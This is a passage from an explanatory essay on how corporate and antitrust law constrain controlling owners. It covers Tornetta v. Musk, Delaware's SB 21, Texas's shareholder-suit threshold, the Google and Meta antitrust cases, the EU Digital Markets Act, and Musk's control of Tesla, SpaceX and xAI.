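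Richard Tornetta, who owned nine shares, brought a derivative suit over Musk's pay plan, and in January 2024 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick ruled in his favour in *Tornetta v. Musk*. Musk had only 21.9% of the votes, but she found that he had controlled this transaction. He had set the timetable, nobody had seriously bargained with him over the plan's size, and the board had not compared it with pay at other companies. Shareholders had also voted without knowing about some directors' ties to him. She applied the entire fairness standard, found that the defendants had not proved the plan fair, and cancelled all of it. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of CEO Compensation Package* (2025) puts the plan's value at $55.8 billion.

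McCormick also wrote that Musk believed he had a moral duty to put his wealth towards colonizing Mars and saw his Tesla pay as a way to fund that. Pay is therefore an important way around the law on personal projects. A controller who had Tesla build a Mars colony would be spending his co-owners' money and might have to justify it in court. If the company first pays him enough, he can build the colony with his own money, and his co-owners can object only when the company sets his pay.

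Tesla asked shareholders to approve the plan again in June 2024 and sent them McCormick's full opinion. A majority of the disinterested shares voted yes, but McCormick refused to let a vote held after the trial reverse her judgment. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the award on 19 December 2025 in *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation*. Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point* reports that the award was by then worth more than $100 billion.

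The justices disagreed about whether Musk had done anything wrong, so they ruled only on the remedy. Rescission, the cancellation of a deal, requires a court to put both sides back where they started. The court could not do this for Musk, who had already worked six years to earn the options. The rise in the value of shares he already owned didn't count as payment for that work, because Tesla had not offered it in exchange. Tornetta had given up his requests for other remedies, so the court could award only nominal damages of $1.

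The decision restricts one remedy, undoing the transaction, more than it changes an owner's duties. The court contrasted Tornetta's case with one from 2007, in which a judge made a company president return a $3 million bonus. That remedy, disgorgement, takes away what a wrongdoer gained and doesn't require returning both sides to their original positions. Someone suing over a finished monument would likewise do better to seek repayment than to ask a court to undo the project. If the controller had to repay the full $1 billion, she would pay for the monument herself and her co-owners would lose nothing.

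Small shareholders can bring such cases only because lawyers work on them for years in the hope of a fee. McCormick had awarded Tornetta's lawyers $345 million. The Supreme Court cut this to four times their ordinary charges, a sum Tesla had earlier calculated as $54.5 million. That is still a generous fee for a case that won one dollar, and lawyers in future cases can't count on the same treatment.

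### Delaware loosens its rules

While the Tesla appeal was pending, Delaware rewrote its law on controlling shareholders. Musk had moved Tesla to Texas, and other companies were considering leaving. The law firm Potter Anderson, which represented the state when a shareholder challenged the new law, says officials wanted to protect Delaware's position as the leading home for companies and the fees it earns from them. According to Plural Policy's *SB 21* (2025), the Senate passed the bill 20 to 0 and the House 32 to 7, and the governor signed it on 25 March 2025.

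Under the current Delaware Code, a court dealing with a controller's conflicted transaction works through several steps.

1. *Is there a controller?* Someone qualifies by having a majority of the votes or the right to choose most of the board. A person with less than a majority qualifies only with at least a third of the votes, authority over the management of the business, and as much power in practice as a majority holder. Musk's 21.9% would no longer be enough.
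2. *Did independent people approve the deal?* A committee of at least two disinterested directors can approve it, if they know the important facts, have the power to refuse, and act in good faith and without gross negligence. Alternatively, disinterested shareholders can approve it by a majority of the votes they cast. Either protects the controller from damages and from court orders based on a breach of fiduciary duty. Only a buyout of the other shareholders still needs both.
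3. *Were the directors really independent?* At a listed company, the court presumes so if the board has found that a director meets the stock exchange's standards of independence, including independence from the controller. Only "substantial and particularized facts" can rebut this, and the controller's having chosen the director isn't sufficient evidence by itself.
4. *If nobody independent approved it, was it fair?* The controller can still defend the deal by showing that it was fair to the company and its shareholders, which is the old entire fairness test.

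SB 21 also makes it harder for shareholders to get evidence. They often inspect company records before deciding whether to sue. Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) explains that courts had begun letting shareholders see emails and text messages as well as board minutes. The new law largely restricts shareholders to formal documents, unless they can show a compelling need and strong evidence that they require more. In an automated company, the most revealing records would probably be the owner's instructions to her AI agents, which are more like emails than board minutes.

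Several of the earlier cases might never have reached trial under these rules. The committee that approved Southern Peru's purchase bargained badly, but it might well have met a standard of good faith without gross negligence. In the SolarCity case, Musk would not have counted as a controller, and the vote of the other shareholders would have protected him if they were properly informed. The outcome for his pay award is less certain, because McCormick found that both votes on it had followed misleading statements. A court could still have issued an order against the craigslist poison pill, because SB 21 allows such orders against devices meant to prevent a change of control.

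Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder of the power company Clearway Energy, challenged SB 21 after Clearway bought assets from its controlling shareholder for $117 million (Mondaq, *SB 21 Survives*). He argued that the legislature had taken away the Court of Chancery's constitutional powers and cancelled shareholders' existing claims. Delaware's Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026. *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* (Jenkins, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning that Rutledge could still bring his claim in the same court, but under standards he found less favourable. The legislature was entitled to change those standards, even for past transactions.

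The ruling shows that the shareholder check offers little long-term protection. Delaware was free to weaken it within weeks of the bill's introduction, and had a reason to do so because companies could reincorporate elsewhere.

### Texas and the right to sue

Texas went further in May 2025 with *S.B. No. 29*, which lets a listed company set a minimum shareholding, as high as 3% of its shares, for bringing a derivative suit. Shareholders may combine their holdings to reach the minimum. The law also writes the business judgment rule into statute for listed companies. A shareholder suing a director or officer must rebut the presumption that the defendant acted properly, and prove that the defendant breached a duty through fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers.

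Southwest Airlines adopted the 3% ownership threshold for derivative suits two days after the governor signed the law, according to The Texas Lawbook. Vladimir Gusinsky, a shareholder, had already written to complain about the board's decision to end free baggage. He owned 100 of about 491 million shares, according to Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* (2026), and now needed 14.7 million to sue on the company's behalf. At $30 a share, that many would cost more than $440 million.

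A federal judge dismissed Gusinsky's suit in March 2026. Berman Tabacco's *Texas Court Enforces New Ownership Threshold for Shareholder Derivative Suits* (2026) describes this as the first time a court had applied the law. Gusinsky also argued that the directors had breached their duties by adopting the threshold. The judge ruled that this was a derivative claim, so the threshold barred it too.

The Dodge brothers and eBay would easily have met a 3% threshold, but Tornetta's nine shares would have fallen far short. The large investment funds that own more than 3% of most big companies could still sue, but they seldom do. The threshold applies to derivative suits, the kind that matters most for tunnelling. Delaware's Supreme Court held in 2021 that when a company overpays its controller, the claim belongs to the company, so a shareholder has to bring it as a derivative suit. If Texas courts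 take the same view, a controller who overcharged her company could face no lawsuit unless a very large shareholder was willing to sue.

One argument for the ownership threshold is that without it, a person with 100 shares can impose legal costs on all the other shareholders over an ordinary business decision, such as the baggage fees in Gusinsky's complaint. But the law applies the same threshold to suits about theft. A requirement based on the seriousness of the claim rather than the size of the shareholding would weaken the check on controlling owners less.

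### Arbitration instead of court

For decades, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, discouraged companies from going public with rules that force shareholders to take disputes to private arbitrators. In September 2025, the SEC removed this obstacle for owners by announcing that such rules would no longer affect its decision to let a company's share offering go ahead.

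The SEC's policy covers claims under federal securities law, such as a claim that a company lied to investors. State law still governs suits over fiduciary duty. Lawyers read a 2025 change to Delaware law as ruling out most of these clauses, so the policy matters more for companies incorporated elsewhere.

An arbitration clause can require each investor to bring a separate case. Suppose a company's false statements cost 100,000 investors $500 each. Together they have a $50 million claim, which is well worth a lawyer's time, but an investor acting alone would have to spend far more than $500 to prove the same facts. Arbitration is also usually private and produces few published decisions, so later shareholders and the public would learn less about what the company did.

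### Six ways to benefit from weaker rules

Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026), in *Controllers Unbound*, expect the new rules to cost investors a great deal. They put the combined value of American companies with a controlling shareholder at more than $13 trillion, and companies incorporated in Delaware make up 92% of it. They identify six ways in which a controller could now benefit at other shareholders' expense:

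- *Selling shares without losing votes.* The company gives every shareholder new non-voting shares as a dividend. The controller sells hers and keeps all her votes. Meta tried something similar in 2016, and shareholders stopped it by suing.
- *Removing sunsets.* Bebchuk and Kastiel reviewed the founding documents of companies that had promised to end their founders' extra votes after a time. Most did not require outside shareholders' consent to cancel the promise.
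- *Very large pay awards.* The Tesla plan gives other controllers a model to follow.
- *Partial buyouts.* A controller who buys the whole company still needs both a committee and a shareholder vote. One who buys a business that brings in 40% of its revenue may need only the committee.
- *Deals and opportunities.* A controller with several companies can have them trade with one another, or give a promising new business to the one in which she has the largest stake.
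- *Moving to another state.* The controller can move the company somewhere with even weaker rules, generally without the other shareholders' consent.

Bebchuk and Kastiel doubt that independent directors will prevent this. A controller can keep interviewing candidates until she finds two who are likely to agree with her. If only one qualified person in ten would approve anything she proposed, she would need to interview about twenty. If the two she picked refused, she could replace them and try again.

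Bebchuk and Kastiel tried to measure the effect of SB 21 with an index that other economists had used to compare how well countries protect investors from self-dealing. They estimate that SB 21 lowers Delaware's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from between 0.75 and 0.9 to 0.5. In the original study of the index, a score 0.25 lower was associated with a stock market about 24% smaller relative to the economy. Bebchuk and Kastiel caution that this can't give a precise estimate for the United States, because the study compares countries that differ in many other ways and nobody yet has several years of data on companies under the new rules.

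Jill Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, responded to the paper at a conference. Fisch (2026) pointed out that shareholder litigation may have been excessive before SB 21, in which case less of it could help investors. The evidence on this is mixed. She added that most studies of tunnelling outside the United States cover companies without dual-class shares, and that SB 21 did not cause the growing influence of famous founders. She also said that the paper proposes no solution except returning to the old law.

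*What Europe Can Learn from the Law Economics of Delaware SB 21* (2026) distinguishes controllers with the kind of vision Goshen and Hamdani defend from those who divert company money to themselves, but SB 21 protects both equally. Fewer lawsuits would help a founder with an unpopular but good idea, though the business judgment rule already protected most such ideas. The freedom SB 21 adds applies mainly to conflicted transactions, where co-owners face the greatest danger.

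### Whether investors agreed to it

A defender of these rules can answer that nobody has to buy the shares. If a company's documents give its founder permanent control and limit lawsuits, investors can pay less for the shares or not buy them, and a court that added protections later would be giving them something they had not paid for. Fisch asked why so many people wanted to invest in SpaceX, given its Texas incorporation, unequal votes and protection from shareholder suits. Perhaps they accepted those terms because they valued the founder's leadership.

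The second vote on Musk's pay is some of the best evidence for this view. Shareholders had a judge's detailed account of what was wrong with the award, and most of them still voted for it. The evidence is imperfect because Tesla also warned them that a replacement plan could produce an accounting charge of more than $25 billion, and McCormick found other parts of the company's explanation misleading.

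The argument is much weaker when the rules change after people have invested. Southwest's shareholders bought before the 3% threshold existed, and SB 21 applies to transactions made before it passed. The judge in Gusinsky's case answered that shareholders had always known the board could amend the bylaws, according to The Texas Lawbook. That may be legally correct, but investors can't sensibly price every right that a board or legislature might later remove. People who save through funds that track the whole stock market don't choose individual companies.

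Shareholders' consent also can't justify harm to people who never bought shares. If an investor knowingly accepts a founder's private police force in return for a cheap share, the people it polices still haven't agreed to it.

### Owners without co-owners

In 1919, the year Henry Ford lost the case brought by the Dodge brothers, he and his family bought out every other shareholder for about $106 million. This produced the wholly family-owned company that Means described, and Ford could sell cars as cheaply as he liked. The owner of a highly profitable automated company might do the same, so that she no longer had to answer to other shareholders. SB 21 applies its strictest rules to buyouts, so she would first have to pay a fair price or win the approval of both a committee and the other shareholders.

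The fairness test in the Delaware Code would then have almost no effect, because it concerns only whether a transaction is fair to the company and its shareholders. Creditors of an insolvent company can bring claims on its behalf, but an automated company might borrow little.

Corporate law protects outsiders a little better when a company breaks the law. Directors breach their duty if they knowingly have the company commit crimes, even profitable ones, and shareholders can sue them for it. That might help against an illegal police force at a company with co-owners, if one of them objected and owned enough shares to sue. At a wholly owned company, enforcement would be left to prosecutors and regulators. Delaware's attorney general can also ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that abuses its powers, which would end its legal existence, but officials very rarely do this to large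 businesses.

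## Antitrust law: what it can and cannot reach

Most of corporate law no longer constrains an owner who has bought out her fellow shareholders, but antitrust law still applies to her company. It protects competition rather than shareholders, so customers, rivals and governments can all bring cases. They have to show harm to competition in some market, so antitrust law can't reach the many things an owner can do with a company that cause no such harm.

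### What the law forbids

Most American antitrust cases rest on three provisions. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, such as price-fixing between rivals. Section 2 forbids companies from monopolizing a market. Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly.

An agreement under Section 1 needs at least two independent parties. The Supreme Court ruled in *Copperweld* (1984) that a company and a subsidiary it wholly owns count as one party. If ten robot makers agreed to stop selling to a particular customer, they would probably break the law, but a single company with ten robot divisions could make the same decision without violating Section 1.

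A company violates Section 2 of the Sherman Act by gaining or keeping monopoly power through predatory or exclusionary conduct, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States and Federal Trade Commission as Amici Curiae*. Paying shops not to stock a rival's product could qualify. Having a monopoly doesn't by itself violate Section 2, and neither does making a better product.

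To decide whether a company has monopoly power, a court first has to define the market. In the 1950s du Pont made almost 75% of the cellophane sold in the United States. In *United States v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co.* (1956), the U.S. Supreme Court defined the market as all flexible wrapping, because buyers could use alternatives such as waxed paper and foil. Cellophane made up less than a fifth of that market, so du Pont won.

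Competition authorities now define a market by asking whether a single seller controlling the whole supply of a product could profitably raise its price by about 5%. This test can be applied only to products that have buyers and a price. Suppose a robot costs $60,000 to make and sells for $100,000. A 5% increase raises the profit on each robot from $40,000 to $45,000, so the increase is profitable unless the seller loses more than a ninth of its sales. If it would lose more than that because buyers would switch to other machines or hire people, the market is wider than robots.

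### Growth by itself is lawful

The Aluminum Company of America, or Alcoa, remained the only American producer of new aluminium for decades after its patents expired in 1909. The government lost its case against Alcoa at trial in 1941. Too few Supreme Court justices could hear the appeal, so Congress let a lower appeals court decide it, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York recounts in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1950).

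In 1945 Judge Learned Hand ruled that Alcoa had broken antitrust law. But he made an exception for companies that come to dominate a market through superior skill, foresight or industry, according to LexPlug's *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America*. Alcoa didn't qualify because it had repeatedly expanded before demand rose, which left newcomers no room. Earlier convictions, such as Standard Oil's in 1911, had required more overt misconduct, according to EBSCO's *Alcoa Is Convicted of Violating the Sherman Antitrust Act*.

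An owner who builds factories as fast as she can could be liable under Hand's reasoning. Later decisions have given firms more room to expand. In 1980 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, dismissed its own complaint that du Pont had used a cheaper process to take most of the growth in the market for a white pigment.

The modern position comes from *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). A 1996 law required the telephone company Verizon to share its network with competitors. A New York law firm that used one of those competitors sued, alleging that Verizon had filled the competitors' orders badly to drive their customers away. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim. It called the chance to charge monopoly prices "an important element of the free-market system" because the hope of such profits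 encourages people to take risks. It also worried that judges would discourage hard competition by mistaking it for abuse.

*Trinko* confirmed that a monopolist generally has no duty to help its rivals. Some lower courts had recognized an exception for an "essential facility", something rivals need and can't reasonably duplicate. The Congressional Research Service's *The Distinction Between Monopoly and Monopolization in Antitrust Law* notes that the ruling put this exception in doubt.

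### A company that uses most of what it makes

No court has ruled on a company that makes its own robots, energy and chips and uses most of them itself. The analysis below is an inference from these precedents, and a court might reason differently.

Suppose the world makes 100 million robots a year. One owner's company makes 80 million, uses 76 million in its own mines and factories, and sells 4 million. Other makers sell the remaining 20 million, so there is a market for 24 million robots. If the company uses all the chips and electricity it produces, it has no customers for them and charges no price, so a court would struggle to say that it monopolizes the sale of either.

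The owner's share of the robot market would be 17% if the court counted only the robots it sells, and 80% if the court counted all the robots it makes. The judges in *Alcoa* faced the same choice. The trial judge left out the aluminium that Alcoa turned into its own products, included recycled metal, and got 33%. On appeal, Judge Hand counted everything Alcoa made, excluded recycled metal, and got over 90%. He reasoned that each finished product Alcoa sold reduced the demand for raw aluminium. The same reasoning would cover robots that make goods for sale, but it fits robots that build a monument on the Moon poorly, because the monument takes no sales from anyone. Hand thought 33% was certainly too little for a monopoly, so the owner would win if the court counted only sales and put its share at 17%.

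If the court accepted the 80% figure, a plaintiff would still have to show that she had excluded rivals. *Trinko* would probably protect her if she refused to sell them chips. The best-known exception applies to a company that abandons a profitable arrangement. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the owner of three ski mountains stopped offering a profitable joint ticket with a smaller neighbour. She would therefore be safer if she had never sold chips to outsiders than if she had sold them and then stopped. She would be at much greater legal risk if she paid copper mines not to supply anyone else.

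If she bought a mine, a chip maker or a power company, the authorities could challenge the purchase under Section 7, and they usually get to review large deals before they close. Section 7 wouldn't apply if she reached the same position by building factories herself, because there would be no merger.

Nearly all the owner's antitrust risks come from dealing with outsiders, and a self-sufficient company does less of that. It also has fewer potential opponents in court, because a company that sells little has few customers to overcharge. An overcharged customer can claim three times the loss. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that publishers including Gannett and the Daily Mail are seeking damages from Google after the government won a case against it.

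A private police force, like the monument, would not violate antitrust law, unless the owner used the force against competitors. Lobbying is explicitly protected. In 1961 the Supreme Court held in *Noerr* that railroads could campaign together for laws that would hurt trucking companies. Antitrust law therefore mostly cannot reach an owner who persuades a legislature to give her special privileges, though she would still have to obey bribery and campaign finance laws.

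### Mergers between companies in different markets

Authorities measure market concentration with an index, calculated by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the results. When companies with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by 2*ab*, so a merger between companies with 20% and 10% of the same market adds 400 points. American guidelines from 2023 presume a merger is unlawful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. If a company with 80% of the rocket market buys one with 10% of the car market, the index doesn't rise in either market.

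Antitrust law can reach a merger between companies that do not compete with each other. In 1957 Procter & Gamble, the largest American maker of detergents, bought Clorox, which sold almost half of the country's household bleach. Procter & Gamble made no bleach, so the number of bleach companies stayed the same. The FTC objected anyway, and ten years after the purchase, in *FTC v. Procter & Gamble* (1967), the Supreme Court agreed that Procter & Gamble had to give Clorox up. The Court reasoned that Procter & Gamble's advertising budget and discounts would discourage newcomers, that small bleach makers would fear retaliation, and that Procter & Gamble itself had been the most likely newcomer.

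Officials largely lost interest in this kind of case from the 1980s, partly because a large owner's lower costs can benefit customers. The 2023 merger guidelines, which the Trump administration kept in 2025, again warn against mergers that entrench or extend a dominant position. In 2023 the FTC used a similar argument against the drug company Amgen, which was buying Horizon Therapeutics for about $28 billion. The FTC feared that Amgen would offer insurers discounts on its popular drugs if they favoured Horizon's. Amgen promised not to, and the FTC let the purchase go ahead.

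Antitrust authorities can therefore challenge a merger of companies in different businesses, such as the proposed one between SpaceX and Tesla, but they need a specific account of how it would hurt competition. It isn't enough that one person would control rockets, cars and robots.

### What the recent cases changed

American authorities have tried to break up a large technology company in three recent cases and failed each time, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Amazon and Apple still face monopolization trials. The table also includes a European case in which no break-up was sought.

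| Case | From start to main ruling | What the company had to change |
|---|---|---|
| FTC v. Meta | December 2020 to November 2025 | Nothing |
| United States v. Google (search) | October 2020 to September 2025 | Share some search data with rivals and end exclusive deals, but keep the Chrome browser |
| United States v. Google (advertising technology) | January 2023 to September 2026 | Connect its tools to rivals' tools and stop favouring its own, but keep its advertising exchange |
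| European Commission and Google (Digital Markets Act) | March 2024 to July 2026 | Pay €890 million and stop favouring its own services in search and restricting app developers |

The FTC wanted Meta to sell Instagram, which it bought in 2012, and WhatsApp, which it bought in 2014. After nearly five years of litigation, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had not proved a monopoly in "personal social networking", as Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) reports. He found that Meta competed with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC appealed in January 2026, arguing that he should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the FTC sued rather than at trial, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Meta replied that friends' posts now make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To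 Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). The FTC was still pursuing its appeal in October.

If a market changes during a long case, a monopoly may disappear before the judge rules. A fast-growing owner might instead benefit from delay because its share of output keeps rising. If the firm grew 40% a year and the rest of the world 10%, as in the earlier example, a firm that made 20% of world output when the government sued would make about 45% by the end of a five-year case.

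Judge Amit Mehta ruled for the government in 2024, finding that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. But in 2025 he refused to make Google sell Chrome, and he let it keep making the payments as long as the deals weren't exclusive. Both sides have appealed. The authorities want the payments stopped, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), while Google says it won customers fairly. Both sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, as Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports.

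Investors don't seem to have found Mehta's order very damaging. The share price of Google's parent, Alphabet, rose by 45% in the following year, adding $1.3 trillion to the company's value, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). But much of that rise probably reflects enthusiasm about AI, so it is a poor measure of what the order cost the company.

The second Google case concerned the software that websites use to sell advertising space and the exchange on which advertisers bid for it. Judge Leonie Brinkema found in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolized both markets and tied the two products together. The Justice Department asked her to make Google sell the exchange. It argued that conduct rules would require Google to act against its own interests under indefinite court supervision, and that Google could manipulate its algorithms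 in ways that would be hard to detect.

On 2 September 2026, Brinkema refused to order a sale. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, explains that she considered a sale too complex, noted that no buyer had committed, and thought that sharing data and connecting rival products would achieve the same result. Montoya, who favoured a sale, objects that buyers couldn't commit before inspecting the business. The order lasts six years instead of the fifteen the government wanted, and a court-appointed monitor oversees it.

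The Department of Justice (2026) nevertheless called the outcome "substantial relief", and the order may help. An advertiser's money can now reach websites without passing through Google's exchange. An executive at the advertising firm PubMatic told customers that this opened the market for the first time in about 15 years. Google is appealing, and the Justice Department has kept open the option of appealing too.

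Brinkema's caution suggests that a judge would be reluctant to break up a highly automated company. Google warned her against disrupting its exchange, which handles 55 million requests a second. The possible disruption would be far worse if one company's robots and AI systems supplied a country's food and electricity. Conduct rules would be less drastic, but a monitor would have to check thousands of decisions by the company's AI systems. The monitor would need access to those systems and probably AI tools independent of the owner.

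Both Google judges also treated AI as a possible source of new competition, and Montoya reports that Brinkema counted this against ordering a sale. That reasoning makes sense if AI brings new rivals, and Goldstein and Salib's argument that AI isn't a natural monopoly supports that view. But if AI were making one owner dominant, a court that waited would find the company harder to break up later.

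### Rules that don't require proof of a monopoly

The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which has bound the largest platforms since March 2024, avoids much of the argument about markets by using size thresholds. A company normally becomes a "gatekeeper" if it is worth at least €75 billion, or has €7.5 billion in yearly EU revenue, and runs a platform with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. A gatekeeper may not, for example, favour its own services in its rankings. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide revenue, or 20% for repeat offences, and for systematic violations the Commission can order the company to sell part of its business.

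The Digital Markets Act has changed some products. Apple, for example, now allows rival app stores on iPhones in the EU. In July 2026, the Commission fined Google €890 million, the company's first penalty under the Act, for favouring its own search results and restricting app developers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*). The fine was about $1 billion, less than three days of Alphabet's 2025 profit. The Commission imposed it while the United States was preparing new tariffs (Euronews, 2026, *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs*). Regulating a company can therefore be riskier when a foreign government is willing to defend it.

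The Commission has also pursued Google's advertising business under ordinary competition law. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission considered a partial sale the only effective remedy for the conduct that Brinkema addressed with rules.

The Digital Markets Act would reach an automated company more quickly than the Sherman Act would if the company ran a popular platform. It wouldn't cover a company, however large, that mined metal, made robots and used them itself, because that company wouldn't have 45 million users. A law for that kind of company would need a different threshold, perhaps the company's share of a country's electricity or computing power.

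### Whether private power is itself a harm

Since the late 1970s, American courts have mostly judged business conduct by how it affects consumers, looking at prices, output, quality and innovation. Robert Bork's *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) did much to popularize this consumer-welfare view. It gives judges something they can try to measure, and it protects companies that grow by selling better or cheaper goods. By this standard, the robot company might look like a success, since its prices would probably fall as it grew.

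The older tradition takes its name from Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who joined the Supreme Court in 1916. He thought very large companies endangered democracy even if they were efficient. Hand took a similar view in *Alcoa*, writing that Congress in 1890 had been concerned about "the helplessness of the individual" before great concentrations of capital. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, helped revive this tradition. On the Brandeisian view, the robot company's owner would be a danger even before she ordered any police robots, because people would already depend on her goodwill.

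The Brandeisian view identifies the right problem when an owner wants power over others, but a remedy is hard to design. If an official could break up any company he considered too powerful, he could threaten the ones whose owners criticized him. A fixed size limit would be harder to abuse, but it might break up companies that had become large by serving people well. A break-up would give customers a choice of supplier and make it harder for one person to command everything, but it wouldn't restore workers' leverage.

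American courts are unlikely to adopt a general limit on company size, given *Trinko*. Legislatures could adopt one, and they have sometimes broken up companies by special statute without proof of monopolization.

### When rivals agree to hold back

Antitrust law can also hinder companies that want to restrain themselves. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together and put more effort into safety. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduces the value of a subscription.

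The subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). *Noerr* would protect such requests. The subscribers will have difficulty proving an agreement, because executives who praise the same proposal in public haven't necessarily promised one another anything.

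If the subscribers did prove an agreement, safety would be a weak defence. A professional society of engineers had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that a belief that competition itself is harmful can't justify an agreement to limit it. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least make such talks legally possible.

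Such agreements deserve suspicion, because "safety" would be a convenient excuse for companies that wanted to spend less and charge more. But the law treats a single owner more leniently. If one person controlled all four companies as wholly owned subsidiaries, then under *Copperweld*, she could slow them all down without violating Section 1. She could also speed them all up without any rival left to object.

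## SpaceX, xAI and Tesla: one controller across rockets, AI and robots

Elon Musk controls one of the four AI companies in that lawsuit, though nobody controls all four. SpaceX builds rockets, runs the Starlink satellite internet network and owns xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok. Musk is also chief executive of Tesla, which makes cars, batteries and a humanoid robot called Optimus. Together, SpaceX and Tesla resemble the imagined robot company more closely than any other business does, and Musk has his own project in mind, a city on Mars. Comparing the two is also useful because he runs both but has about a fifth of the votes at Tesla and more than four-fifths at SpaceX.

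### A robot army and a pay vote

On a Tesla earnings call in October 2025, Musk told investors that he didn't feel comfortable building a "robot army" unless he had "a strong influence" over it. He also wanted his share of the votes to be small enough that shareholders could fire him if he went insane. In January 2024, he had asked for about 25% of the votes and written that he would otherwise prefer to build AI and robotics products outside Tesla.

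Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, warned shareholders that Elon Musk might leave if they rejected his new pay plan. Musk was in effect threatening to strike, and many shareholders thought nobody could replace him. On 6 November 2025, shareholders approved the plan with more than 75% of the votes cast.

The plan could give Musk about 424 million shares, roughly 12% of Tesla, in twelve instalments. Tesla must reach a market value of $2 trillion for the first instalment and $8.5 trillion for the last, at which point the whole award would be worth close to $1 trillion. Each instalment also requires Tesla to meet an operating target, such as delivering a million robots. Musk's own shares, about 15% of the total, counted in the shareholder vote on the plan, but it would have passed without them. If three-quarters of all shares were voted, for example, about 69% of the other shareholders' votes were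 in favour.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's oil money, voted against the plan. It objected to the size of the award, the dilution of other shareholders and Tesla's dependence on one person. CalPERS, a Californian public pension fund, also opposed the plan.

Even if Musk earns every instalment, other shareholders will be able to outvote him. With 25% of the shares, he would cast about a third of the votes if holders of 70% of the remaining shares took part. Shareholders therefore gave him the influence he had asked for but kept the power to replace the board that employs him. They would find that power hard to use while they believed Tesla needed him.

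At the same meeting, shareholders voted on a non-binding proposal for Tesla to invest in xAI, then a separate company that Musk controlled. Shareholders cast more votes for the proposal than against it, but so many abstained that it fell short of the required majority. Two months later, Tesla still agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI.

### Staff and chips for xAI

Some Tesla shareholders thought much of xAI should have belonged to Tesla. People who run a company normally have to offer it business opportunities in its own field before taking them for themselves. In June 2024, about a year after Musk launched xAI, Rhode Island's public pension fund sued him in Delaware on Tesla's behalf. The fund alleged that he had broken this rule by founding xAI, and that he had hired Tesla employees to work there.

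Three days later another group of shareholders, including the Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund, filed a similar suit. They alleged that Musk had also diverted microchips from Tesla to xAI and his social network X, and used Tesla's data to develop xAI's products. Both groups blamed Tesla's directors for failing to supervise him.

A person with unequal stakes in two companies can gain from this kind of move even if neither company pays the other. Suppose Musk owned half of xAI and a fifth of Tesla. A new AI product worth $1 billion would be worth $500 million to him if xAI developed it, but only $200 million if Tesla did. If xAI developed it, Tesla's other shareholders would miss out on $800 million they could have had, and no payment would appear in Tesla's accounts.

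Musk and the other directors dismissed the claims as "a laundry list of disagreements", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Moves to Exit 11th-Hour Delaware Lawsuit by Tesla Investors* (2025), and argued that investors should thank him for their returns. Tesla's share price did rise, but the complaint could still be right, because Tesla might have been worth even more with xAI's engineers and products. Musk had a better answer about the chips. When CNBC reported in June 2024 that he had redirected 12,000 of them, he replied that they would have sat in a warehouse because Tesla had nowhere to install them.

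No judge has tested either side's account at trial. On the day the second group sued, holders of 63% of all Tesla's shares voted to move the company's legal home from Delaware to Texas and approved a bylaw that sends all derivative suits to Texas courts. In April 2026 Vice Chancellor Bonnie David of Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the suits because of that bylaw, without deciding whether Musk had taken anything from Tesla. The head of the court had reassigned the case to David nine days earlier, after being accused of bias by Musk, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026) recounts.

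The shareholders argued that the old bylaw, which required such suits to go to Delaware, still applied because they had sued while it was in force. One of them, who had sued separately over Musk's share sales, had also signed an agreement with Tesla to bring certain claims only in Delaware. David replied that Tesla had announced the Texas bylaw in April 2024, before anyone sued, and that it took effect before the defendants appeared in court. She also refused to consider whether Texas law was worse for shareholders, because Tesla's shareholders had voted for it.

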